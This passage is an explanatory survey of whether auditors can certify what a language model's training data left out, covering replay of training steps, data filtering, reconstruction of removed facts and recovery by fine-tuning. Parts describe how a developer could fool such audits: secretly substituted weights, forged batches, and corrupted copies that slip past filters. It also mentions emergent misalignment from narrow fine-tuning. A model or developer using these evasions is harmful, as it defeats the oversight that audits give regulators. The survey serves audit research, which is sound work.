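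Even one undeclared step can change the model greatly, and the calculation doesn't account for how far each step moves the weights. A developer could train a second model in secret and substitute its weights in a single step, which random replay would miss 99 times out of 100. Choi and colleagues studied a similar attack, in which the developer joins two training runs. They found that the weights jump sharply at the join and that the model shows no trace of the earlier data. An auditor who can see the checkpoints could look for both signs in addition to replaying random steps, but might still miss a substitute that differs only slightly from the model the declared training would produce.

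The table also assumes that replay never overlooks a false step, but replay compares only the sketch, the optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight. If a developer managed to alter just 11 of 2 billion weights while leaving the sketch and the optimiser state as they should be, a replay would have only about a 1 in 180 million chance of picking an altered weight. The guarantee that Liu and Sharma prove has to allow for such cases, so it is far weaker than the table implies.

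They also searched for such changes deliberately, with full knowledge of the sketch, using a model with 100 million parameters. The sketch still detected every change that meaningfully affected the model's outputs, so the table is probably closer to what happens in practice than the proven guarantee is.

Undeclared steps don't matter for a random password that a machine draws after training has ended.

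### Could the same weights have come from other data?

Even if an auditor successfully repeats every training step, the reported data may not be the data the developer used. In ordinary training, a batch affects the weights only through its average gradient, and two different batches can have nearly the same average. If a developer trained a model on the safe owner's diary, they could later replace each batch that contained a page of it with a different batch that produces almost the same update, and report that instead, which researchers call data forging.

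Thudi and colleagues concluded from this possibility that the weights alone, or even a complete set of checkpoints, cannot prove that a document was absent from the training data. In their view, only claims about the procedure a developer actually ran can be audited.

Later work suggests forging is much harder than it first seemed. The original attack tries many alternative batches and keeps the one that matches best. Suliman and colleagues compared the remaining error with the small differences between honest reruns. When the forger had to replace an entire batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest of those differences in two of the number formats they tested. In bfloat16, a less precise format common in large-scale training, it was about 100 times the largest difference. An auditor who had measured the differences between honest reruns would easily notice errors this large.

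Replacing one example in a batch of 100 is easier, because the other 99 stay the same. In bfloat16, the error was sometimes about as small as the honest differences, and sometimes ten times as large. This is worrying for a certificate, because a developer may want to hide only one document. However, the best forgeries tended to involve examples that the model already predicted well. Such an example has a small gradient, so it was changing the model little at that point. Good substitutes were harder to find early in training, and a forger needs one for every batch in which the document appeared. The largest network in these tests had only 5.7 million parameters, so the margins could differ for large language models.

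A perfect match is even harder to achieve. Suliman and colleagues cite a proof by Baluta and others that existing attacks can't produce one. They also show that finding an exact forgery for simple networks means solving a set of linear equations. The equations may have infinitely many solutions, but few correspond to legitimate examples, such as images whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 255. They conjecture that finding a legitimate solution may be infeasible even for very simple models.

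*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) bounds the proportion of all possible data points that would work as forgeries. It proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that the volume of points whose gradient lies within ε of the target shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 20, making ε ten times smaller reduces the bound by a factor of 10 billion. A forger would therefore have to use very unusual data, which an auditor might detect with statistical tests.

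The auditor can also make forging harder by requiring the developer to commit to each batch during training, as *Training Witnesses* does. The developer then has to find a substitute batch before finishing each dishonest step, instead of searching for one afterwards. Because the replay runs on the same machines, the auditor doesn't need to allow for differences between types of GPU, so a forged step has to match more closely.

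### Why testing the finished model is not enough

It would be simpler to ignore the training run and look for traces of the excluded text in the finished model, an approach called membership inference. A typical test checks whether the model assigns a text an unusually high probability, which may mean that the text was in the training data.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that membership inference tests can't reliably show even that a developer used a particular text. To measure how often a test gives a false positive, outsiders would have to train similar models without the text, which they can't do for a large commercial model. Comparing the text with others written after the model was trained doesn't work either, because the newer texts differ in subject and style. If the text is a published article, an unpublished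 draft of it is a closer match, but the published version may have influenced other texts in the training data, so the comparison could still be misleading.

Their argument is about proving that a text was present, but proving that one was absent is at least as hard. The auditor would need to know how often the test misses a text that the developer did use. A model might learn a fact from a document without giving its exact wording a high probability, and a developer who expected the test could train on a paraphrase. *OVIG* (2026) argues more broadly that methods that look only at a model's final behaviour or at signals planted in its data can help show that a developer used certain data, but don't establish that the developer followed the declared training process.

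Zhang and colleagues do describe some tests with a known rate of false alarms. For example, a news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article and later rank all billion possible numbers by the probability the model gives them. If the model was never exposed to the true number, the chance that it ranks among the top k is at most k in a billion, because the number was chosen at random.

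An auditor could plant such numbers in restricted documents before a developer starts collecting data. If one later ranked near the top, the auditor would have strong evidence of a leak. A middling rank would be only weak evidence against a leak, since models don't memorize all their training data.

### A short program or a long private list

Checking a training step takes about the same amount of work whether the batch came from a short program or a private archive. The two cases differ in how much work the auditor has to do on the data.

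If the developer used a short generator, the auditor can read it, run it with the stated seed and compare its output with the batches in the training record. There are no confidential documents to protect, and nobody has to trust the developer's account of where the data came from. Data forging is no longer a concern if the program and seed fix the order of the data as well as its content, because each step then has only one correct batch and the auditor would notice a substitute. If the model is also small, the auditor can retrain it on the same hardware.

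The auditor should apply the same scrutiny to the program that updates the weights. A developer could provide a harmless generator of addition sums and hide the safe's combination in the update program. Measuring the update program's size wouldn't reveal the combination, so the auditor has to read the program too.

If the training data is a long private list of documents, the auditor may not be able to take it away. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could hand over fingerprints of the documents and reveal the documents themselves only on a secure computer cluster during the audit. The auditor must then match the fingerprints to the training record and search the documents for the excluded fact in every form that a model could learn from. If the developer had added the combination to one document out of ten million before committing to the list, every check on the training would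 succeed, and only the search could reveal the problem. If some of the documents came from a teacher model, the auditor would also need evidence about that model's training.

In both cases, the record has to start from random weights and end with the released file. If it started later, a developer could download an existing language model, fine-tune it on a million addition problems and prove every step of the fine-tuning, but the model could still retain almost everything it had learned before.

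## Measuring what models work out from the data that remain

A complete training record can prove that a model never saw a sentence, but the model may still have worked out its content from the rest of the data. The fourth of the five conditions rules this out. For a random password, the 1/M proof shows that the condition is met. No such proof exists for a derivable fact, so a developer has to rely on experiments that remove something from the training data and measure how much of it the model reconstructs.

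### An unnamed city

*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the prompt or the answer. This reasoning can happen inside the network while the model produces its answer, or gradually during training.

In the best-known experiment, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024, *Connecting the Dots*) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places identified only by numbers. One example gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km. City 50337 was Paris, but the name Paris appeared nowhere in these data. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't simply use the location of a nearby city.

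Someone with a globe could solve this puzzle. The distance from Sydney places the city on a circle, a second distance usually leaves two possible points, and a third picks one of them. GPT-3.5 had to combine statements from separate training examples, then answer questions with none of them in the prompt and no space to write out its reasoning. It correctly named the city that a number stood for 56 per cent of the time. It could also use what it had inferred to choose a typical food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, giving the right dish an average probability of 57 per cent.

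An auditor who searched the fine-tuning data for a sentence linking City 50337 to Paris would have found nothing.

The same method worked for some mathematical functions. After training on pairs of inputs and outputs, models could write down a formula such as x + 883. They did worse when up to 200 of the same examples were in the prompt instead. Treutlein and colleagues take this as a sign that the models worked out the functions during training rather than when asked. If so, the conclusion is already in the weights, and restricting what users can put in the prompt won't remove it.

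The models also failed often. They struggled with more complicated formulas, and when the data mixed two unnamed functions, they identified the pair better than chance but still poorly. The clues were also much cleaner and more plentiful than in an ordinary corpus. Picking one of 1,000 large cities takes about 10 bits of information, and a distance accurate to 500 km provides up to about 5, so a perfect reasoner would need only a handful of distances. GPT-3.5 had about 5,000 statements for each city, and the researchers didn't test how few would be enough. They thought it unlikely that models of the time could infer dangerous knowledge this way. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them, and both models are now old.

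GPT-3.5 had also already learned a great deal about Paris. It only had to link a new label to a familiar city, which is easier than working out something absent from its training data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) gives some support to this reading. According to a summary published by MATS, a programme that pairs new AI researchers with mentors, adding one fixed vector to a model's internal activity can be enough to produce such effects. Fine-tuning may therefore often just push the model towards a concept it has already learned.

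### Combining facts from different documents

A model can also connect two facts it learned separately. Evans gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The model has to recall the year, 1989, and then the winner, Camilo José Cela.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with invented facts, which no model could have memorised beforehand. For example, they taught models that Russ is married to Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. All four models, including GPT-4o, had learned both facts but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The models did much better when they could write out the steps. They could also answer immediately if both facts had appeared in the same document, or if one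 of them came from pre-training.

The failures shouldn't reassure an auditor much, because people normally let current models write out their reasoning. If a developer deletes the sentence "Russ's spouse was born in Showing" but leaves the two facts it follows from, the auditor should assume that the model can still work out where Russ's spouse was born.

Newer models also depend less on writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2025) asked models to chain real facts and answer immediately. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent of two-step questions and 34 per cent of three-step questions right, compared with 9.7 and 3.9 per cent for GPT-4. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. The Gemini scores may be somewhat too high, because Greenblatt couldn't switch off the model's reasoning and had to discard answers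 that visibly used it.

Smaller models seem to lack this ability almost entirely. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, barely beat guessing on a very simple two-step question, even with all the facts in the prompt. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but together they suggest that an auditor can infer little about a large model from a small model's failure.

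*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether a model can use facts from its training to explain something in its prompt. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots talking. The researchers then showed GPT-4o a conversation in which it had apparently behaved like one of them, and asked it for its name.

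After seeing replies in German, GPT-4o was more likely to call itself Pangolin. It did poorly at naming the other two, and examples of Axolotl's style made it less likely to give that name. The smaller GPT-4o mini did poorly with all three. This is weak evidence of a general ability, but it matters for some certificates. For example, a developer might claim that a model can't identify the author of an anonymous letter because the corpus contains nothing that the author wrote, but a description of the author's habits could be enough for the model to identify them.

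### Passages that survive deletion

Models can reconstruct exact wording as well as facts. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. Given the first 25 tokens of each training document, the model produced the next 25 exactly for 151,598 documents. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages and trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of the deleted passages word for word.

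The causes were fairly mundane. The researchers looked up a random sample of the surviving passages and found that the training data still contained near-copies of every one. Other passages, such as a list that counts in Roman numerals, were easy to predict. They found no case of the model creatively reinventing a text.

The 40 per cent figure also applies only to passages the first model had memorised. Models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and such text is more likely than most to have near-copies. If a developer deleted a randomly chosen passage, a new model trained without it would probably be much less likely to complete it.

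Liu and colleagues also tried a stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. The model trained on the remaining text completed far fewer of the passages, about 1 per cent, and most of those were simple patterns. But 1 per cent is still some 1,500 passages, and the filter removed 31 per cent of the training data.

They then showed how someone could evade such filters on purpose. They took texts of about 1,000 characters that were too recent for existing models to have seen, and created up to 2,000 corrupted copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens in each copy with random ones, in different places each time. Even a model with 500 million parameters could reproduce the original text exactly after fine-tuning on these copies. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also worked, because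 it changes how the tokenizer splits the words. Breaking the text into short chunks was much less effective. Larger models generally recovered the text better.

A developer could therefore truthfully certify that no sequence of, say, ten tokens from a document appears in the corpus, even if the model can recite the whole document. Several of the checks described earlier have this weakness, including the table of 50-character pieces and the hashed sequences in *Training Witnesses*. Their results support a claim about the corpus but not, on their own, a claim about what the model can produce.

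If the developer is honest, an auditor can deal with most of the problem by searching for near-copies as well as exact ones. A dishonest developer is harder to catch because, as Liu and colleagues warn, even someone reading the corrupted copies might not recognise the text. The proof about random secrets isn't affected, because it applies only when the corpus is independent of the secret, and a corpus containing corrupted copies of a password is not independent of that password.

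### Removing a whole subject

Deleting particular passages leaves everything else on the subject in place. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove the entire subject of medicine while preserving the closely related subject of biology. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

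The researchers used a small classifier to identify medical text. Document filtering discarded every document that the classifier labelled medical, while token filtering targeted only the medical words and phrases. For example, token filtering can remove a passing mention of *E. coli* from an article about growing vegetables in water but keep the rest of the article. The researchers either let the model read the medical tokens without training it to predict them, or replaced those tokens with a placeholder. Token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering and did less harm to the model's ability in biology.

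The effect is reported as a "compute slowdown", which is the computing used to train the filtered model divided by the estimated amount an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold, and replacing medical tokens caused one of more than 7,000-fold.

These figures can be converted to model sizes because the researchers increased parameters and training data together, so training compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown means the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters (1.8 billion divided by √30). For a 7,000-fold slowdown, the equivalent is about 21 million parameters.

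That is well below 61 million, the size of the smallest model in the series. The same calculation gives a slowdown of about 870-fold for that smallest model. The 7,000 figure therefore seems to depend on extending a trend line beyond the trained models. The slowdown is clearly very large, but its exact size is uncertain.

Other tests gave similar results. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores in science and humanities subjects outside biology and medicine held up. A judge model also rated answers to common health questions from the public. It found the answers from models trained with token filtering 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered model's, and one of them described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

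GPT-3.5 could identify Paris, but these models couldn't reconstruct medicine from biology. One likely reason is that the filter removed clues along with explicit statements, whereas Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave GPT-3.5 thousands of clues. Much of medicine, such as drug names and the results of clinical trials, also doesn't follow from textbook biology. And the models were small, so they were probably poor at inference of any kind.

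The classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11 per cent of tokens, and when the researchers added even a few more errors, filtering became much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text, though this somewhat reduced performance on other subjects. Even a perfect classifier of medical text would leave in text that may improve a model's medical ability without mentioning medicine.

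### Can the trend be trusted at larger scale?

Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown grew with model size, so filtering appears to work better for larger models. Even if this trend continues, models thousands of times larger might still learn what was filtered out.

Suppose a developer filters the data for a model trained with a million times the compute of the 1.8-billion-parameter one. If the slowdown were still 7,000-fold, the filtered model would predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 143 times the smaller model's compute. That unfiltered model would have roughly 21 billion parameters, enough to learn a good deal of medicine. For the new model to predict medical text as poorly as the small filtered one, the slowdown would have to grow a millionfold, to 7 billion. It may well keep growing, but nobody has shown that it grows that fast.

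Rathi and Radford also suggest that scaling may be "U-shaped", with filtering working better as models grow to a certain size and then worse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses. *Nothing from Something* (2026) provides slight evidence for this. It found that training on language first can help a small model learn a new mathematical concept, zero, faster. Models that know more about other subjects may therefore need fewer examples of the missing one. Rathi and Radford call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

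The trend is probably most reliable for details that even an expert couldn't deduce, such as a drug's brand name. It is least reliable for things an expert could work out from general principles, such as the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, because large models have improved most at these.

### Claims about how a model will behave

A developer might also want to certify a disposition, for example by arguing from the absence of deception in a model's corpus that the model won't deceive its users. Such a claim is even weaker, because models can pick up broad tendencies from data that seem barely related to them.

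*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises results that several groups reported in 2025 on an effect called emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned on bad behaviour in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code or giving risky financial advice, began to behave badly in many others. Narrow training can also spread other kinds of behaviour. Models trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act in other ways as if they were living in the nineteenth century, which an auditor reading a list of bird names would have no reason to expect.

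The effect is also hard to predict. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven across questions. Schreiber and Goldstein tried to replicate it and found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly at the largest sizes (cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026).

Careful selection of the pre-training data doesn't seem to prevent narrow fine-tuning from making a model misaligned. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) compared models trained on four mixtures of data, some of which had made the models better behaved before fine-tuning. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets. The pre-training data may still have some influence. In an artificial setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that more exposure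 to the bad variant of a task during pre-training made misalignment spread more widely for a difficult task, but made little difference for an easy one.

### What is hard to reconstruct

Together, these experiments suggest that a fact is hard to reconstruct if the remaining text contains few clues to it and the model has no familiar concept that the clues could point to. A supplier's catalogue number meets both conditions, as does the exact date of a private meeting, unless someone's diary or travel receipts are in the corpus.

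A fact is easy to reconstruct if many documents depend on it. If the location of a secret warehouse were missing from the corpus, delivery times from a dozen towns could still reveal it, as distances revealed Paris. A model that can write out its reasoning can also easily infer anything that follows from two facts in the corpus. Missing text is easy to reconstruct if the corpus contains near-copies of it or if it follows an obvious pattern.

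Skills are harder to judge. Removing nearly all text on a subject from the training data can leave a small model with almost no ability in that subject, as it did with medicine. But no experiment so far shows that this would prevent a frontier model from learning a skill that a good reasoner could work out from related subjects.

### Estimating the risk with small models

An auditor can't usually afford to retrain a large model without the clues to see what changes, but can train small models on the same specification. With the warehouse, the test might work as follows:

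1. Invent 100 warehouses and write delivery records for them like those in the real corpus. Using invented warehouses means that no model can already know the answers, and having 100 of them makes a lucky guess less important.

2. Train three versions of a small model. Give one the delivery records and explicit statements of each location, another only the delivery records, and the last neither.

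3. Ask all three where the warehouses are, and let them write out their reasoning. Call their scores F (full), C (clues only) and N (neither). The share that the model reconstructs is (C − N)/(F − N). If the scores are 80, 20 and 5 per cent, the model has reconstructed 15/75, or 20 per cent, of what the explicit statements would have taught it.

4. Repeat this with several model sizes and random seeds. A share that rises from 1 to 5 to 20 per cent as the models grow is a warning, even if the largest of them still usually fails.

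5. Put the delivery records in the prompt of a much stronger model and ask it for the locations. If it can find them, the certificate should treat the real location as derivable, whatever the small models did.

There is some evidence that small models are a useful guide to larger ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes to training data generally affect small and large models similarly, even when the large model uses 175 times as much compute. The effects sometimes differed when the small model was much smaller than the large one. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) ranked 23 ways of preparing a corpus using small models and a larger one. It examined how closely the rankings matched at different learning rates, which control the size of each training step. An auditor should therefore try several learning rates before trusting a ranking from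 small models.

A high share is a good reason to reject a certificate, but a low share is much weaker evidence for accepting one, because emergent misalignment and the ability to combine facts without written steps both seem to appear mainly in larger models. The test also covers only the clues the auditor thought to imitate. If the real corpus also contains the warehouse's electricity bills, a model could use them to find the warehouse even though every small model failed to find it from the delivery records.

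## Allowing for prompts, search tools and further training

The first four conditions concern a file of weights, but people use a system built around that file. The system adds a prompt and often a search tool, a database, or a memory that saves notes from one conversation and inserts them into later ones. Someone may also fine-tune the weights after the auditor has signed. The fifth condition is that neither these additions nor later fine-tuning supplies what the corpus left out.

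A model whose weights are independent of the safe's combination can still state it if the user pastes in a letter from the owner that contains it, if the search tool finds it on a forum, or if the memory holds a note from an earlier mention of it. The earlier bound on leaks covers these routes too. If the outside text carries at most b bits about the combination, the chance of a correct guess is at most 2^b in a million. But the combination takes only about 20 bits, and a 2-kilobyte web page can hold 16,000 bits, so limiting the amount of text hardly helps, and the certificate has to limit what the text can contain.

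There is no such bound for skills or for large bodies of specialist knowledge, so a developer has to rely on experiments.

### Removing a subject from a larger model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used models with 6.9 billion parameters, larger than those Rathi and Radford used. They tested these models without the missing information, with it in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on it.

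They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers and worked questions. They wanted to keep out biological knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses, and they measured that knowledge with a public set of exam questions that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for it.

Their filter has two stages:

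1. A program searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus. This was true of about 92 per cent of the web documents.

2. A small classifier reads the rest and discards those that it judges to be about the subject.

Building and running both stages took less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.42 per cent of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent from the final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase only, where it removed 4.96 per cent.

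The list of terms was deliberately broad. In a test on labelled documents, it caught 98 per cent of the relevant ones, but around half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. The 2 per cent it missed may not matter much if the aim is to make a model bad at a subject, but, as with the dated corpora, it is too much for a certificate about a particular fact.

O'Brien and colleagues first gave the models closed-book tests, in which the prompt contains only the question. In the harder version, the model didn't see the four possible answers together. The researchers measured the probability it assigned to each one separately and counted the most probable as its choice. The unfiltered model got 36.3 per cent right and the strictly filtered model 24.4 per cent, about what guessing would score (25 per cent). On ordinary multiple-choice questions, filtering lowered the score less, from 43.0 to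 35.4 per cent, even after the researchers had removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The average on four general tests barely changed (56.1 against 55.5 per cent).

The near-chance score is good evidence that the filter worked, but the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, so these models had little of the knowledge to lose. A stronger model might keep more of it after the same filtering.

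### Resistance to fine-tuning

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 papers about the subject, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this much better than models that were trained on unfiltered data and then given a safeguard in post-training. Such post-training safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps, and O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering improved resistance more than tenfold.

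They also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the subject. This quickly undid one of the best post-training safeguards but did not change the filtered models' scores. A company that fine-tunes a certified model on its own unrelated documents may therefore not need a new certificate, at least for this kind of knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large number, because anyone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, and note that the collection from which they took their papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

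### When the answer is in the prompt

For an open-book test, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each of 1,000 summaries of scientific papers. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer without the summary, and that a non-expert would find hard without it and trivial with it. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the summary was in the prompt, so the filtered models could still use the facts that the filter had removed.

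A post-training method called circuit breaking did interfere with this. It scrambles a model's internal activity when text on the unwanted subject appears, and models trained with it often failed to use an answer they had been given. Combining it with data filtering gave better protection than either method alone. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the summaries, every defence failed. Circuit breaking can therefore support a claim about a system only where users cannot change the weights.

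In reply to the open-book result, O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker who can give the model a search tool could use that tool directly, so the model probably adds little. This is convincing for a simple fact, such as the combination to a safe, which a burglar could look up without a language model.

This reply is less convincing for a task that requires someone to find, understand and combine many sources. A model might read 500 papers overnight and work out which three matter, while a novice with the same search tool would give up. The open-book test doesn't measure how often this happens, because its questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the summary. To rely on this reply, a developer would need an experiment that compares people who have only search with people who have both search and the model.

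A filtered model's ability to use supplied information can also be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting such a model could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. The weights would then be the same for everyone, and the company could withdraw access without retraining.

### Teaching Python to a model from 1930

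Facts are easy to supply in a prompt, but skills should be harder because a few pages can't hold years of practice. Levine and colleagues tested this with talkie, the model trained on English from before 1931, by checking whether such models could write programs in Python, which appeared some sixty years after their cutoff.

The researchers gave the programming test HumanEval to models of increasing size, each paired with a "modern twin" of the same architecture trained on web text, including code. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by the start of a new function for the model to complete. The researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was right.

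The models trained on old text did far worse than their twins but solved some problems. All their correct programs were either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the encoder and changed only a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. It might also have been luck, since a model with 100 attempts can try several small changes.

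That scoring rule is generally lenient. Under it, a model that is right once in a hundred attempts has a 63 per cent chance of solving a problem (1 − 0.99^100). The rule is still the appropriate one for a certificate if the user can check answers easily, as a programmer can by running the code.

A little of this skill could have come from leaked text, because talkie can describe some events after 1930. But a model trained on much code would probably have written more than one-line programs. More importantly, the scores rose slowly but steadily with scale, though Levine and colleagues say the ability is still far from notable. Certifying that talkie cannot program because its corpus contains no programs would have been nearly accurate, but the trend gives little reason to expect the same claim to hold for much larger models.

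Further training brought the old model much closer to its twin. *talkie-1930-coder*, posted by the user ricdomolm on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes fine-tuning talkie on 100,000 step-by-step records of software engineering work. The fine-tuned model solved an average of 20 out of 446 real software problems, or 4.48 per cent, while the modern twin solved 5.75 per cent after the same fine-tuning.

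The twin solved about 26 problems on average, more than talkie solved in any of its five runs (16 to 23), so training on web text probably helped. But both scores are close to zero, so the test may be too hard to show how much. Even so, talkie can repair a few modern programs after one round of fine-tuning. An auditor who had seen only its original pre-1931 corpus, which predates electronic computers, would not have predicted this.

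### What it costs to undo a filter

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of recovery in dollars. Their models learn from protein sequences much as a language model learns from sentences. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins.

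The filter had more effect on larger models. One test scored how well the models' predictions ranked laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. For proteins in the filtered category, removing the data lowered the score by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion, but had no significant effect on the smaller models. Scores for other proteins hardly changed.

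The filtered models still improved at the missing category as they grew. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered model's score rose by 0.071, about 36 per cent of the unfiltered model's rise of 0.196, so the gap between them widened. A certificate that reports only this gap would mislead a regulator, because it would not show that the filtered models had improved.

Fine-tuning on the missing data restored average performance at every model size. The smallest models had recovered by the researchers' first check. The most expensive recovery, for a model with 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, and cost $47 to $79. The original training needed about 5,700 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations), by the usual rule of six calculations per parameter per token. Recovery needed at most 24 exaFLOPs, less than 0.5% of the original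 amount.

The cost of undoing the filter rises with model size. It rose between 32-fold and 83-fold from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, a 20-fold increase in size. If another 20-fold increase had the same effect, undoing the filter on a model with 60 billion parameters would cost roughly 1,500 to 6,500 dollars. That is a long extrapolation from one training run per model. Maiwald and colleagues say the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but these figures suggest that a small company could still afford it at 60 billion parameters.

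They also estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about 50 dollars today, if the attacker already had the data. The resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found is impressive compared with other safeguards, but testing it to its limit would cost little.

The largest filtered model recovered some performance even without the missing data. When the researchers fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements for permitted proteins only, its score on the filtered category rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 per cent of the gap to the unfiltered model as it stood before fine-tuning. On a separate set of tests, chosen to have no close relatives in the fine-tuning data, it closed 33 per cent of the gap. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia had produced no such recovery in O'Brien's models. The difference is probably that the permitted measurements taught the same task as the missing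 ones, whereas the Wikipedia articles neither contained the missing facts nor gave practice in anything related. A certificate about a skill should therefore list fine-tuning on related subjects as a change that could invalidate it.

### Training against the unwanted subject

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make recovery harder. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed the most medical 20 per cent of the corpus. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most strongly medical of the removed documents.

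They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Tokens needed, filtering alone | Tokens needed, DETER | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.53 |
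| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.36 |

The ratio rises quickly, though Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler setting for the largest model, so the last two rows are not strictly comparable. General performance fell only slightly. But 2.09 million tokens is about as much text as twenty books, or 0.01 per cent of the text the model was trained on. Every method they tested eventually failed, and they describe their aim as making recovery harder.

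With filtering alone, the largest model needed no more tokens than the smallest. In the protein study, larger models did need more, and Maiwald and colleagues note that their result conflicts with one of Rathi and Radford's. It is therefore unclear whether filtered language models become harder to retrain as they grow, beyond needing more compute per token.

Glarou and Jaggi tested how well models predict medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues asked about specific facts. This may explain why 0.10 million tokens were enough here when O'Brien's filtered models were still resistant after 305 million. Predicting papers depends partly on their vocabulary and style, which a model can learn quickly. Glarou and Jaggi's results on medical exam questions fit this explanation. They continued fine-tuning their largest model to about eight times the number of tokens in the table, and it still did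 worse on these questions than the model with filtering alone.

The method has a drawback for certificates. The removed documents shape the weights during the reversed steps, so they are part of the corpus. If one of them contained the safe's combination, the weights would no longer be independent of it, and someone might in principle recover it by looking for digits to which the model assigns unusually low probability. A developer who wants to use the 1/M proof should either avoid this kind of training or search the removed documents as carefully as the rest of the corpus.

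The proof holds however much further training a model receives, provided the new data are independent of the secret. For example, training on a billion tokens about locks would leave the model's chance of naming a random combination at one in a million, but training on a single note containing the combination, repeated often enough, could raise that chance to nearly 100 per cent.

### Search tools with a date limit

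A developer who wants to keep a search tool might set it to return only pages from before a certain date, as economists and forecasters often do when they test a model on past events. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked how well this date filter works.

They took 393 resolved forecasting questions and searched for each one on Google, with the date filter set to the day the question opened. They repeated this on DuckDuckGo for all but four of the questions. They then used a language model to score each of about 73,000 pages for information from after the cutoff.

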